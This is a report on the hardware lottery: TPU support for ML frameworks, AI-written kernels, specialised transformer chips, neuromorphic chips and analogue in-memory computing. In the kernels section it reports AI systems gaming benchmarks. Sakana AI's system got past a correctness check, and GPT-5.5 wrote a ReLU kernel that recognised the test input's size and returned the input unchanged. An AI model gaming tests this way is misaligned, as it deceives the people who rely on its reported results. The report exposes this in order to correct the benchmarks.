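| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Popular functions were no more likely to work, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU. Functions most often failed because nobody had written a kernel for them on that chip. JAX did best because Google designed it with TPUs in mind.

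Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting a list of numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. A standard convolution took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU.

A real project would slow down less than these tests did. The tests were tiny, so much of their time probably went on moving data and compiling the program, which a long training run does only once or alongside other work. The software also dates from 2022 and 2023. The failures are more worrying for new ideas than the slowdowns, because a program stops if even one function it needs is missing.

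### Kernels written by AI

AI may be able to supply the missing kernels. *The Next 700 Accelerated Layers*, which introduced the compiler that Nair and Jiang used, argued that the great effort needed to write custom operations was slowing innovation, but language models can now write them in minutes.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to generate changes to a program, measures each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.

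Claims of larger gains need checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. It then had to admit that its system had exploited a flaw in the test program that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

KernelBench, the usual benchmark, has 250 problems and had similar weaknesses. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported an apparent 374-fold speedup by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that checked for the test input's size and returned the input unchanged. The benchmark had also compared kernels with PyTorch running in a slow mode that does not use the GPU's matrix units for 32-bit numbers, although programmers can turn those units on with one line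 of code.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the comparison and added tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs. Across all the problems, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. It was still the best of the seven models they tested. The table shows GPT-5.5's results after the corrections, with averages that cover only the correct kernels.

| Problems | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed, PyTorch = 1 |
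|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Whole networks | 96% | 32% | 0.92 |

The average understates how useful the kernels are, because a programmer can use the ones that are faster than PyTorch's and keep PyTorch's code for everything else. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five attempts at each kernel, but the models couldn't run a kernel, measure it and improve it, as AlphaEvolve does. The tests took place in May 2026, and the same companies have released stronger models since. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which could make them impractical in a large model.

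Newer benchmarks are meant to close the loopholes. *FastKernels* (2026) lists one that compares kernels with the physical limits of NVIDIA's B200 chip instead of with other software, and two that test programs running on several GPUs at once. *KernelGenBench* (2026) covers chips from different makers, which is closer to the problem Mince and colleagues found.

KernelBench mostly tests operations that engineers at NVIDIA and PyTorch have spent years tuning. A researcher with a new idea has no tuned kernel to compete with. For a capsule layer that copies 100 times too much data, a kernel at half the ideal speed would be a huge improvement. The correctness scores therefore matter most for the hardware lottery, and they are already high. But software cannot add circuits to a chip, so even a perfect kernel would not let the H100 skip scattered zeros in its matrix units or convert LogFMT numbers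 efficiently.

### Chips built for one model

Some companies are making even more specialised chips. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. It could not run convolutional networks, LSTMs or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, but the company said it would be ten times as fast and cheap as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The risk is that customers' algorithms will change. The analyst's blog XPU.pub pointed out that data-centre chips designed only for convolutional networks had become obsolete when customers switched to transformers.

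Etched has since broadened its design. In August 2026 it raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). By then its machines were running mixture-of-experts models and "non-transformer designs", according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, mentions Mamba. Etched may have changed course because transformer-only hardware would have been a poor fit for the hybrid models that several developers now release.

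Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, went further and built a single model into its chip. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are part of the circuit, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, almost ten times as fast as the fastest rival, at a tenth of the power. An ordinary chip that read 8 billion one-byte weights for every token would need 136 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to match that speed, about 40 times what an H100 has.

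The chip can run only that model, with small adjustments (CNX Software, 2026). It stores most of the weights in 3 bits each, which makes the answers somewhat worse, and Bajic, who runs Taalas, promises 4 bits in the next version. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy the company and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026), so AMD seems to see hard-wired chips as an addition to programmable ones.

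Such chips do little to stop researchers from trying new ideas, because the chips cannot train models and laboratories will keep using GPUs and TPUs for that. They matter later, when a new method has to compete for customers with an old one that runs ten times as fast. By the formula for Lisp machines, a tenfold lead lasts about five years if ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months. But the model is likely to go out of date well before the chip loses its lead. Llama 3.1 was nineteen months old when Taalas launched its product in February 2026.

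For now, the trend towards easier programming looks stronger. Etched moved towards flexibility as soon as it had customers, and AI-written kernels make flexible chips more useful each year. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, writing on Computer Architecture Today, suggest using AI to design chips and algorithms together, which could help with missing circuits as well as missing kernels.

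## Why have neuromorphic chips not replaced graphics chips?

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain that graphics chips lack. Most keep memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic, and their artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes. A part of the chip that receives no spikes uses very little power. The engineer Carver Mead introduced the approach in the 1980s, and IBM, Intel and several universities have since built large working machines. Unlike capsule networks, spiking networks have had chips designed for them, but nearly all AI still runs on GPUs and TPUs.

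### How a spiking neuron works

Where an ordinary unit adds up its weighted inputs once, a spiking neuron keeps a running total V over a series of timesteps. In the integrate-and-fire model, a simple and common version, the neuron does the following at each timestep t:

- add the inputs: V ← V + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)
- if V exceeds a threshold θ: output 1 and subtract θ from V
- otherwise: output 0 and keep V

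Here sᵢ(t) is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a single input with weight 0.4 spikes three times in a row. V rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the neuron fires on the third spike and starts again from 0.2.

Because each input is 0 or 1, the chip doesn't need to multiply. It adds the weights of the inputs that spiked and skips the rest. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester, interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), describes putting processors to sleep until a spike wakes them. Engineers call this event-driven processing.

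A spiking neuron can represent a larger number by firing more often. Over T timesteps it can fire from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 levels. An ordinary network can represent the same levels with log₂(T + 1) bits, so three timesteps of spikes carry as much information as one 2-bit number.

### Energy and the share of active neurons

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used this equivalence to compare spiking networks with dense ones of the same structure. In its model of a typical neuromorphic chip, adding a weight takes only 0.054 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending a spike to the next core takes about 3 picojoules, because each spike travels as a separate message with its own routing information. Sending numbers in a fixed order takes 0.25 picojoules per bit. Reading an 8-bit weight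 takes about 0.3 picojoules, a value inferred here from the paper's reported thresholds.

Take three timesteps, and let r be the share of inputs that spike at each one. The energy per input, in picojoules, is roughly

- spiking: 3 × r × (3 + 0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 10r
- dense, with 2-bit numbers: 2 × 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.82

The 0.02 is for arithmetic, and assumes that the dense network skips the four-fifths of its inputs that are zero.

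| Inputs spiking at each timestep | Spiking, picojoules per input | Spiking energy ÷ dense energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 8% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1.51 | 1.8 |

Neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, which use less energy than conventional networks only if few neurons fire at each timestep. Yan and colleagues put the break-even firing rate at 30% for a single timestep, 8.2% for three and, with 4-bit weights, 5.7% for five. Spiking networks replace multiplication with addition, but this saves little energy because nearly all of it goes on moving data.

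They then measured firing rates in VGG16, a convolutional network for images, and put them into the energy model with more realistic assumptions about distances and reuse of weights. With three timesteps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, 5.5% of the neurons spiked at each step. The spiking version used 1.3% less energy than the dense version but classified only 82% of the pictures correctly. With six timesteps, its accuracy rose to 93%, but it used 1.8 times as much energy as the dense version. The spiking version used more energy in 11 of the 12 cases.

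These are calculations, not measurements on a chip, and they apply to neurons that represent numbers by how often they fire. A neuron that signals by the timing of a single spike needs fewer spikes. Still, *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) uses a different energy model and also concludes that the energy saving is "inherently conditional" on the network's design and how rarely it spikes.

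Some tasks also require a minimum amount of firing. Wang (2026), in *The Sparsity Ceiling*, derives a limit for recurrent networks, which have to hold what they have read in the activity of their neurons. If each of H neurons fires with probability ρ, together they can carry at most

H × (−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)) bits

A group of 1,000 neurons must fire at least 1.3% of the time to hold 100 bits and 11% of the time to hold 500 bits, and 11% is past the break-even point in the table. Wang found that the neurons in a spiking transformer could fire as little as 2% of the time without further loss of quality, but only because the transformer stores its past in a KV cache, which brings back the memory traffic that neuromorphic chips are meant to avoid.

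### From TrueNorth to Hala Point

IBM's TrueNorth chip had one million neurons and 256 million synapses (connections) and drew about 65 milliwatts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Intel followed with its Loihi chips, and its Hala Point system holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in one cabinet, with 128 billion synapses in total. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software on a million small processor cores of the kind found in phones.

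| Machine | Year | Neurons | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | 65 milliwatts |
| Loihi | 2018 | 131,000 | usually under 1 watt |
| SpiNNaker, full machine | 2018 | up to 1 billion | about 100 kilowatts |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | up to 1 million | about 0.7 watts when running a language model |
| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | up to 2.6 kilowatts |

In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM ran image and speech classifiers on TrueNorth at 1,200 to 2,600 frames a second, using 25 to 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best of the time. SpiNNaker's best-known result is in neuroscience. In 2019 Rhodes and colleagues used it to simulate a patch of cortex with 77,000 neurons in real time, twice as fast as the best GPU program at the time. Researchers have also run a network wired like a fly's brain on Loihi 2.

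Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from the company's Loihi chip in 2021 and reported that ordinary feed-forward networks gained little or nothing from it. But networks that relied on recurrence, spike timing or very sparse activity did some jobs, including certain optimisation problems, with orders of magnitude less time and energy.

Later chips have moved closer to ordinary accelerators. A message between neurons on Loihi 2 can carry a 32-bit number instead of just a spike. Each SpiNNaker 2 chip has 152 cores and can simulate about 150,000 neurons, but it also has multipliers for conventional neural networks.

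IBM's 2023 chip, NorthPole, spreads 224 megabytes of memory among its arithmetic units, as a neuromorphic chip would, but it doesn't use spikes. It runs ordinary dense networks at 8 bits or fewer on a fixed schedule. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts its energy efficiency on image recognition at up to five times that of an H100. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second while drawing 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token. Dharmendra Modha led both NorthPole and the earlier TrueNorth, which had a million spiking neurons, and his group got its best results after it stopped using spikes.

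NorthPole doesn't have to fetch data from off-chip memory as a GPU does, but it has much less memory. The on-chip memory in neuromorphic designs (SRAM) costs more than 20 times as much per bit as the DRAM that GPUs use for their main memory, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill more than 6,000 NorthPole chips.

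### Training without a useful gradient

Backpropagation uses the slope of each unit's output, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A spiking neuron's output stays at 0 until V reaches the threshold and then jumps to 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope, so the signal vanishes at the first layer of spiking neurons.

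A surrogate gradient works around this. The network spikes as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the training program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead, such as

βσ(β(V − θ))(1 − σ(β(V − θ)))

With β at 10, this is 2.5 when V is at the threshold and less than 0.07 when V is 0.5 away. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that only just fired or only just failed to. The gradient is technically wrong, but it points in a useful direction often enough for networks to learn. Researchers can also train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one, as Yan and colleagues did with almost no loss of accuracy.

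Researchers usually do either kind of training on GPUs, because most neuromorphic chips lack the memory and precision for backpropagation. A GPU normally spends as long on a silent neuron as on an active one, and it must repeat the work for every timestep and store each V for the backward pass. Researchers therefore develop spiking networks mostly on chips that run these networks inefficiently.

*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) gives a measure of that penalty. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU, a partly spiking language model with 194 million parameters generated 22.8 tokens a second, compared with 91.5 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. By a rough estimate, the spiking model used three times as much energy per token. On a CPU, it was only about 20% slower than GPT-2, but moving to the GPU made GPT-2 3.7 times as fast and the spiking model only 1.15 times as fast. Better GPU kernels might narrow the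 gap.

Many published energy savings are also estimated from models run on GPUs. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) trained and ran its spiking models on GPUs, counted how many neurons fired, and scaled down its count of operations in proportion. Yan and colleagues object to estimates based only on arithmetic because such estimates leave out the energy used to move spikes and weights.

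### Language models on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was the first serious attempt to run a modern language model on a neuromorphic chip. The paper adapts a model with 370 million parameters whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 (times a scaling factor), so additions replace nearly all the multiplications. The model is recurrent, which suits a chip that stores each neuron's state beside the neuron. Its neurons exchange 16-bit numbers, so it isn't strictly a spiking network. The table shows generation for one user at a time, with texts of 500 tokens.

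| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, 370 million | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Same design, 370 million | H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Transformer, 370 million | H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2, 500 million | Jetson Orin Nano | 13.4 | 0.79 |

The Jetson, NVIDIA's small board for robots and other devices, is the fairer comparison. Loihi 2 was about three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy.

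The H100 figures in the table reflect the software more than the chip. At 2 bytes per weight, the transformer fills 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in 0.22 milliseconds. By the roofline rule, the H100 could generate up to about 4,500 tokens a second, 200 times the speed in the table. When it could read a 16,000-token prompt in parallel, the H100 ran the adapted model at 84,600 tokens a second and used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 6,632 tokens a second and 3.7 millijoules per token on Loihi 2.

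The model was also weak. It averaged 39.6% on six language tests, against 41.1% for a similar transformer and 51.1% for Qwen2, which had more parameters and much better training. The Loihi 2 tests left out the first and last layers, which convert between words and vectors. Abreu and colleagues expected the full model to need 31 chips, or one for every 12 million parameters. At that rate, all of Hala Point would hold about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that data centres run, though each Loihi 2 chip has only about a twenty-sixth of the H100's area.

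In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to set small activations to zero, which let it skip 80% of the multiply-and-add steps. Its average test score fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. They project 224 tokens a second at 75 millijoules each, a 5.4-fold improvement in both speed and energy use. They calculated the speed from the earlier Loihi 2 measurements and did not run the new model on the chip. These projections may be optimistic, because Abreu and colleagues had estimated 59 millijoules per token from one chip and then measured 405 on 24 chips.

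*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) does report measurements, for a hybrid model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The FPGA generated 643 tokens a second at 0.044 joules each. An RTX 5090, a current gaming GPU, ran the same trained model at 407 tokens a second and 0.403 joules each. But the GPU used 32-bit fractional numbers, which take more energy than the FPGA's integers, and the power sensors on the two devices were not calibrated against each other. The test also covered only short texts. The ninefold energy saving is promising, but it would probably shrink if the GPU program were tuned to save energy.

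### The speed claims of 2026

In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from medical images 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100, according to *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026). *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the paper in *Science*, describes a method that moves a surface into place in small steps. A neural network computes each step, and the program then checks the error and adjusts the size of the next one. GPUs do this badly because the work is sequential and involves a lot of waiting. The new chip computes inside its memory arrays (the subject of the next section) and uses a natural drift in the memory cells to help with the steps.

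The A100 dates from 2020, and the 478-fold figure combines hardware measurements with simulations. The new chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast as other chips designed for such calculations, so much of its lead over the A100 comes from being specialised. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) gives no comparison with a brain that would support its title. The result could matter for surgery and medical imaging, but it has little bearing on language models, which mainly multiply matrices.

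In August, Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reported a claim that a device from Northwestern University needs "10,000 times fewer calculations". The device imitates the cerebellum, which ignores expected signals and reacts to surprises. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat. *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection* (Sangwan, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of operations with "existing silicon-based approaches", not with a named GPU. Live Science reports that the device is only twice as fast. A device that responds only to unusual signals is well suited to a heart monitor, but a language model has to process every token.

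A third result, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, has the same limits. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports that a spiking network on an FPGA classified emotions from brain recordings with 97.5% less energy than EEGNet, a standard network for this task. About 35% of its neurons fired, which only halved the computation compared with a dense network. Most of the fortyfold saving must therefore have come from other differences, such as a simpler input or the circuit design.

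### Neglected or outperformed?

Supporters can argue that spiking networks never had a fair chance. Gamers paid for GPUs, and programmers then spent a decade tuning kernels for them, while most neuromorphic machines stayed in research laboratories. Fellous and colleagues say that memory limits have stifled the joint design of chips and algorithms, partly because the circuits for connecting a chip to DRAM are proprietary and too expensive for universities. Researchers also have to train spiking models on hardware that gains nothing from spikes. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still predicts "a large economic impact" within 10 to 20 years.

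Lack of money explains less about IBM and Intel, which could afford DRAM connections and good software and had working chips for years. On ordinary networks their spiking chips showed little advantage, and both companies then loosened or dropped the binary spike. Fellous and colleagues want more investment in the field, but they also ask whether binary spikes still make sense. They note that unpredictable access to DRAM is slow and inefficient, and that updating a network layer by layer may remain the best compromise. So connecting spiking chips to larger memories would weaken one of their main advantages.

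For the dense networks that dominate AI, the evidence suggests that neuromorphic chips have not replaced graphics chips because spiking offers too little advantage. Spikes save energy only when very few neurons fire, and in most of the accurate spiking networks that researchers have tested, neurons fire too often for this to happen. The useful parts of neuromorphic design also work without spikes. The NorthPole chip puts memory beside arithmetic, and mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights idle for each token.

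The hardware lottery may have done more damage in training. Nobody has trained a large spiking network on a machine that skips silent neurons during both training and use, so it is unknown whether experiments that needed less computation would have led to networks that fire less and perform better. For now, the best prospects for neuromorphic chips are in small devices that monitor for rare events. Even there, Fellous and colleagues point out, they have to compete with the AI processors in smartphones, more than a billion of which are sold each year.

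## Why has analogue computing stayed marginal in AI?

An analogue chip represents numbers as continuous physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of as ones and zeros. A simple analogue circuit can multiply a matrix by a vector in one step, without moving the matrix out of memory. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, and GPUs often have to wait for the matrix to arrive, so analogue hardware seems to suit them almost perfectly. Companies have sold analogue neural chips on and off since 1989, but nearly all AI still runs on digital ones, mainly because the rest of the computer is digital. Converting signals between analogue and digital uses up much of the energy that the analogue circuit saves.

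### Multiplying with resistors

The circuit is a grid of wires with a resistor at each crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through it. The inputs are voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, a resistor with voltage V across it passes a current of GV, the product of a weight and an input. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a column wire add up, so column j carries

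Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …

Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The conductances, in microsiemens, are 10 and 30 in the first column and 20 and 5 in the second. The columns then carry

- first column: 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 microamps
- second column: 20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 microamps

A grid with 256 rows and columns does 65,536 multiplications in a single step. Conductance cannot be negative, so engineers use at least two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other. The devices are usually memory cells that keep their settings without power. Flash cells hold trapped charge, while phase-change cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Engineers call this approach analogue in-memory computing.

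### What erodes the advantage

Analogue weights are never quite right, and they change over time. The conductance of a phase-change cell drifts according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

If the drift exponent ν is 0.05, an illustrative value, a cell's conductance falls by 11% each time its age grows tenfold. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) explains that a chip can rescale its outputs to correct the average drift. But each cell drifts at its own rate, so errors still build up. At best, the IBM chip in the paper was about as precise as a digital one with 3- to 4-bit weights.

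Reading the answer is expensive too. A converter has to turn each column's current into a digital number, which may need many bits. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives the example of cells with 32 levels in a grid of 256 rows. A column's total can take about 32 × 256 values, so reading it exactly takes 13 bits. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) estimates the energy of a b-bit conversion at supply voltage V, in thousandths of a picojoule, as

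(100b + 0.001 × 4^b)V²

At 1 volt, an 8-bit conversion takes 0.87 picojoules and a 13-bit conversion takes 68 picojoules. Spread over the column's 256 multiplications, the 13-bit conversion adds 0.27 picojoules to each, nearly as much as the 0.3 picojoules a digital chip needs to read an 8-bit weight from memory beside its arithmetic units. Designers therefore either use fewer bits and lose some accuracy, or feed in the inputs one bit at a time, which requires more conversions.

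The best-known energy breakdown comes from ISAAC, a 2016 design that was modelled but not built. The table shows the power use of one tile, a block of 96 grids.

| Part of the tile | Milliwatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue-to-digital converters | 192 | 58% |
| Digital-to-analogue converters | 48 | 15% |
| Digital memory, links and other circuits | 61 | 18% |
| Resistor grids | 29 | 9% |

ISAAC's grids do nearly all the multiplying but use only an eleventh of the power. Even including the power used by the converters, *ISAAC* calculates that the design would do 2.2 times as many operations per watt as a digital rival. *Newton* (2018), a later design, concentrates on reducing the converters' power use.

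Writing weights to analogue memory is slow. To set a cell, IBM's phase-change chip sends a pulse, checks the result and adjusts the next pulse, up to 30 times. Each round takes about 0.9 microseconds, so setting one cell can take 27 microseconds, while multiplying a vector by a whole 256-by-256 weight matrix takes about 0.13 microseconds. Slow writing makes training impractical, because training changes every weight after every batch. It also rules out ordinary attention, which multiplies by keys and values that the network has only just computed and would first have to write to the cells.

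Digital circuits still have to do the remaining work, such as activation functions and adding up results from several grids. In its more accurate mode, the IBM chip did 2.48 trillion operations per joule when only multiplying. A complete LSTM step used 5.24 microjoules, which works out to at most 1.6 trillion operations per joule.

### ETANN and ANNA

Intel announced ETANN, the Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network, in 1989. It stored 10,240 weights with about 6 bits of precision and processed 2 billion connections a second. Mark Holler, one of its developers, compared it with eight other neural chips in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems* and concluded that most had far too few weights for their speed, calling such chips "supersonic slugs". ETANN could use each weight nearly 200,000 times a second, whereas a synapse in the brain handles around 100 pulses a second.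 For speech and vision, Holler wanted a chip with 10 million weights and half of ETANN's speed.

The ETANN chip also behaved differently from its simulation. In *Fast Recognition of Noisy Digits*, Kidder and Seligson (1993) copied a trained network onto the chip and had to adjust the weights to suit it. The adjusted network misread 0.9% of printed digits and rejected another 3.7% as unclear. The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to use ETANN in a missile's guidance system, but few other applications. Intel's next neural chip, the Ni1000, was all digital, according to Tech Monitor.

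Bell Labs intended its 1991 ANNA chip for character recognition. The chip stored 6-bit weights as charge on capacitors, which it had to refresh regularly, and passed 3-bit numbers between layers. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) reports that the chip read 1,000 handwritten digits a second. *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip* gives an error rate of 5.3%, compared with 4.9% at full precision. Retraining to suit the chip brought the rate back to 4.9%.

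A circuit board with ANNA on it ran networks 10 to 100 times as fast as the board's digital processor alone. Moving data and instructions to the chip limited its speed, and a dedicated control circuit could have made it up to ten times faster. But an analogue chip with a fixed design and 4,096 physical weights could not keep up with digital chips for long. By the formula for Lisp machines, even a hundredfold lead lasts only ten years if digital chips double in speed every eighteen months.

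### Measured efficiency since 2022

IBM's 64-core chip holds 4.2 million weights and includes digital circuits for the other steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, it classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. The researchers had trained the network with artificial noise in its weights so that it would tolerate imprecise cells. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes another IBM design, which ran a much larger speech network, with 45 million weights, across several chips but had no digital cores for the remaining steps.

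*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares these chips with others, including a new one from IBM and the memory maker Micron. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they show only how closely each chip matched its own software version.

| Chip | Memory | Weights per chip | Trillion operations per joule | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
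| Mythic, 2022 | Flash | 80 million | 5.2 | not given |
| IBM, 64 cores, 2022 | Phase-change | 4.2 million | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| IBM, speech, 2023 | Phase-change | 8.9 million | 20 | 0.9 |
| Test chip, 2025 | Resistive | 66,000 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | Stacked flash | 25 million | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Digital test chip, 2026 | SRAM | 131,000 | 62.8 | not given |

These results are far below early hopes. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) calculated that analogue circuits would use 270 to 430 times less energy than digital ones. An H100, with a listed power of 700 watts, can do 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so even if it drew 2.5 kilowatts, it would do 14 trillion per joule. 4-bit arithmetic is also closer than 8-bit to the real precision of the analogue chips. The GPU figures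 cover the whole chip, while most figures in the table cover only the grids and the circuits around them.

Analogue chips compare better with GPUs when processing one input at a time, because a GPU then runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. But a digital chip can get much of the same benefit by storing its weights next to its arithmetic circuits, as IBM's NorthPole does. The most efficient chip in the table does digital arithmetic inside its memory, so it needs no converters, although its efficiency figure excludes the energy used to reload weights.

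The IBM and Micron chip improves on capacity, storing about 5 million weights per square millimetre, compared with under 70,000 for the phase-change chips. At that density, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would fill about 700 chips the size of an H100 instead of at least 50,000. Only one layer of each flash stack multiplies at a time, but this would matter less for a mixture-of-experts model, since most of its weights are idle at any given time. Accuracy is still a concern, since it fell from 79.8% in software to 76.6% on the chip in a harder version of the picture test, with 100 classes.

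### Mythic's collapse and return

Mythic, an American start-up, designed flash-based chips for cameras, drones and other small devices. Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Expands Product Lineup with New Scalable, Power-Efficient Analog Matrix Processor* describes a card with 16 chips that holds 1.28 billion weights and performs 400 trillion operations a second at 75 watts. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) reports that the company had raised $165 million but ran out of cash in November 2022, before it had any revenue. Investors rescued it with $13 million the following March.

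Mythic raised another $125 million in December 2025. The company claims 100 times the performance per watt of GPUs and up to 750 times as many tokens per second (SiliconANGLE, *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round*, 2025). Microchip (2026), which supplies the memory cells for Mythic's next chips, gives a target of 120 trillion operations per joule, 23 times what the 2022 chip achieved. EnCharge, a rival, is aiming for 200 trillion operations a second at 8.25 watts, or 24 trillion per joule (Peddie, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, 2026).

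Mythic has also bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, said that matrix multiplication is "95% of the problem" and that the other 5% needs a digital partner (Harold 2026, *Mythic and Videantis*). If those are also the shares of energy, eliminating the energy used for multiplication would cut the total only 20-fold. A hundredfold saving would also require the digital part to become at least five times as efficient.

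### Analogue transformers

Most analogue designs leave attention to digital circuits. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) simulated such a design for BERT, a Google language model, with the fixed weights stored in phase-change memory. With noise added in training, BERT's accuracy came close to that of software. In 2025 Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM adapted larger models, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, in a similar way. Under simulated analogue noise, these models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights.

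In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues designed a circuit for computing attention that stores keys and values in gain cells, which hold charge and are quick to rewrite. In their simulations, attention took up to 100 times less time and 10,000 times less energy than on a GPU, with text quality similar to GPT-2's. These savings apply only to attention, and a chip would still have to handle the model's other layers.

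*Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* reports an experiment with physical devices. A small transformer block that stayed analogue throughout used 0.09 millijoules per operation, compared with 0.32 for a version that repeatedly converted signals between analogue and digital, and 5.37 for a GPU. The GPU comparison probably overstates the analogue advantage, because a GPU wastes a lot of energy on tasks too small to fill it. The 72% reduction relative to the other analogue version is more informative, because it shows how much energy the conversions use.

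### Optical and thermodynamic chips

Optical chips multiply with light. A modulator dims a beam in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. The light loses little energy on the way, but the chip still needs energy to convert digital signals into light and back. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published measurements of an optical processor that ran BERT with nearly normal accuracy. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, while an H100 does 1.4 trillion. Investors remain interested, and Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart* (2026) reports an investment in Neurophos, another optical start-up.

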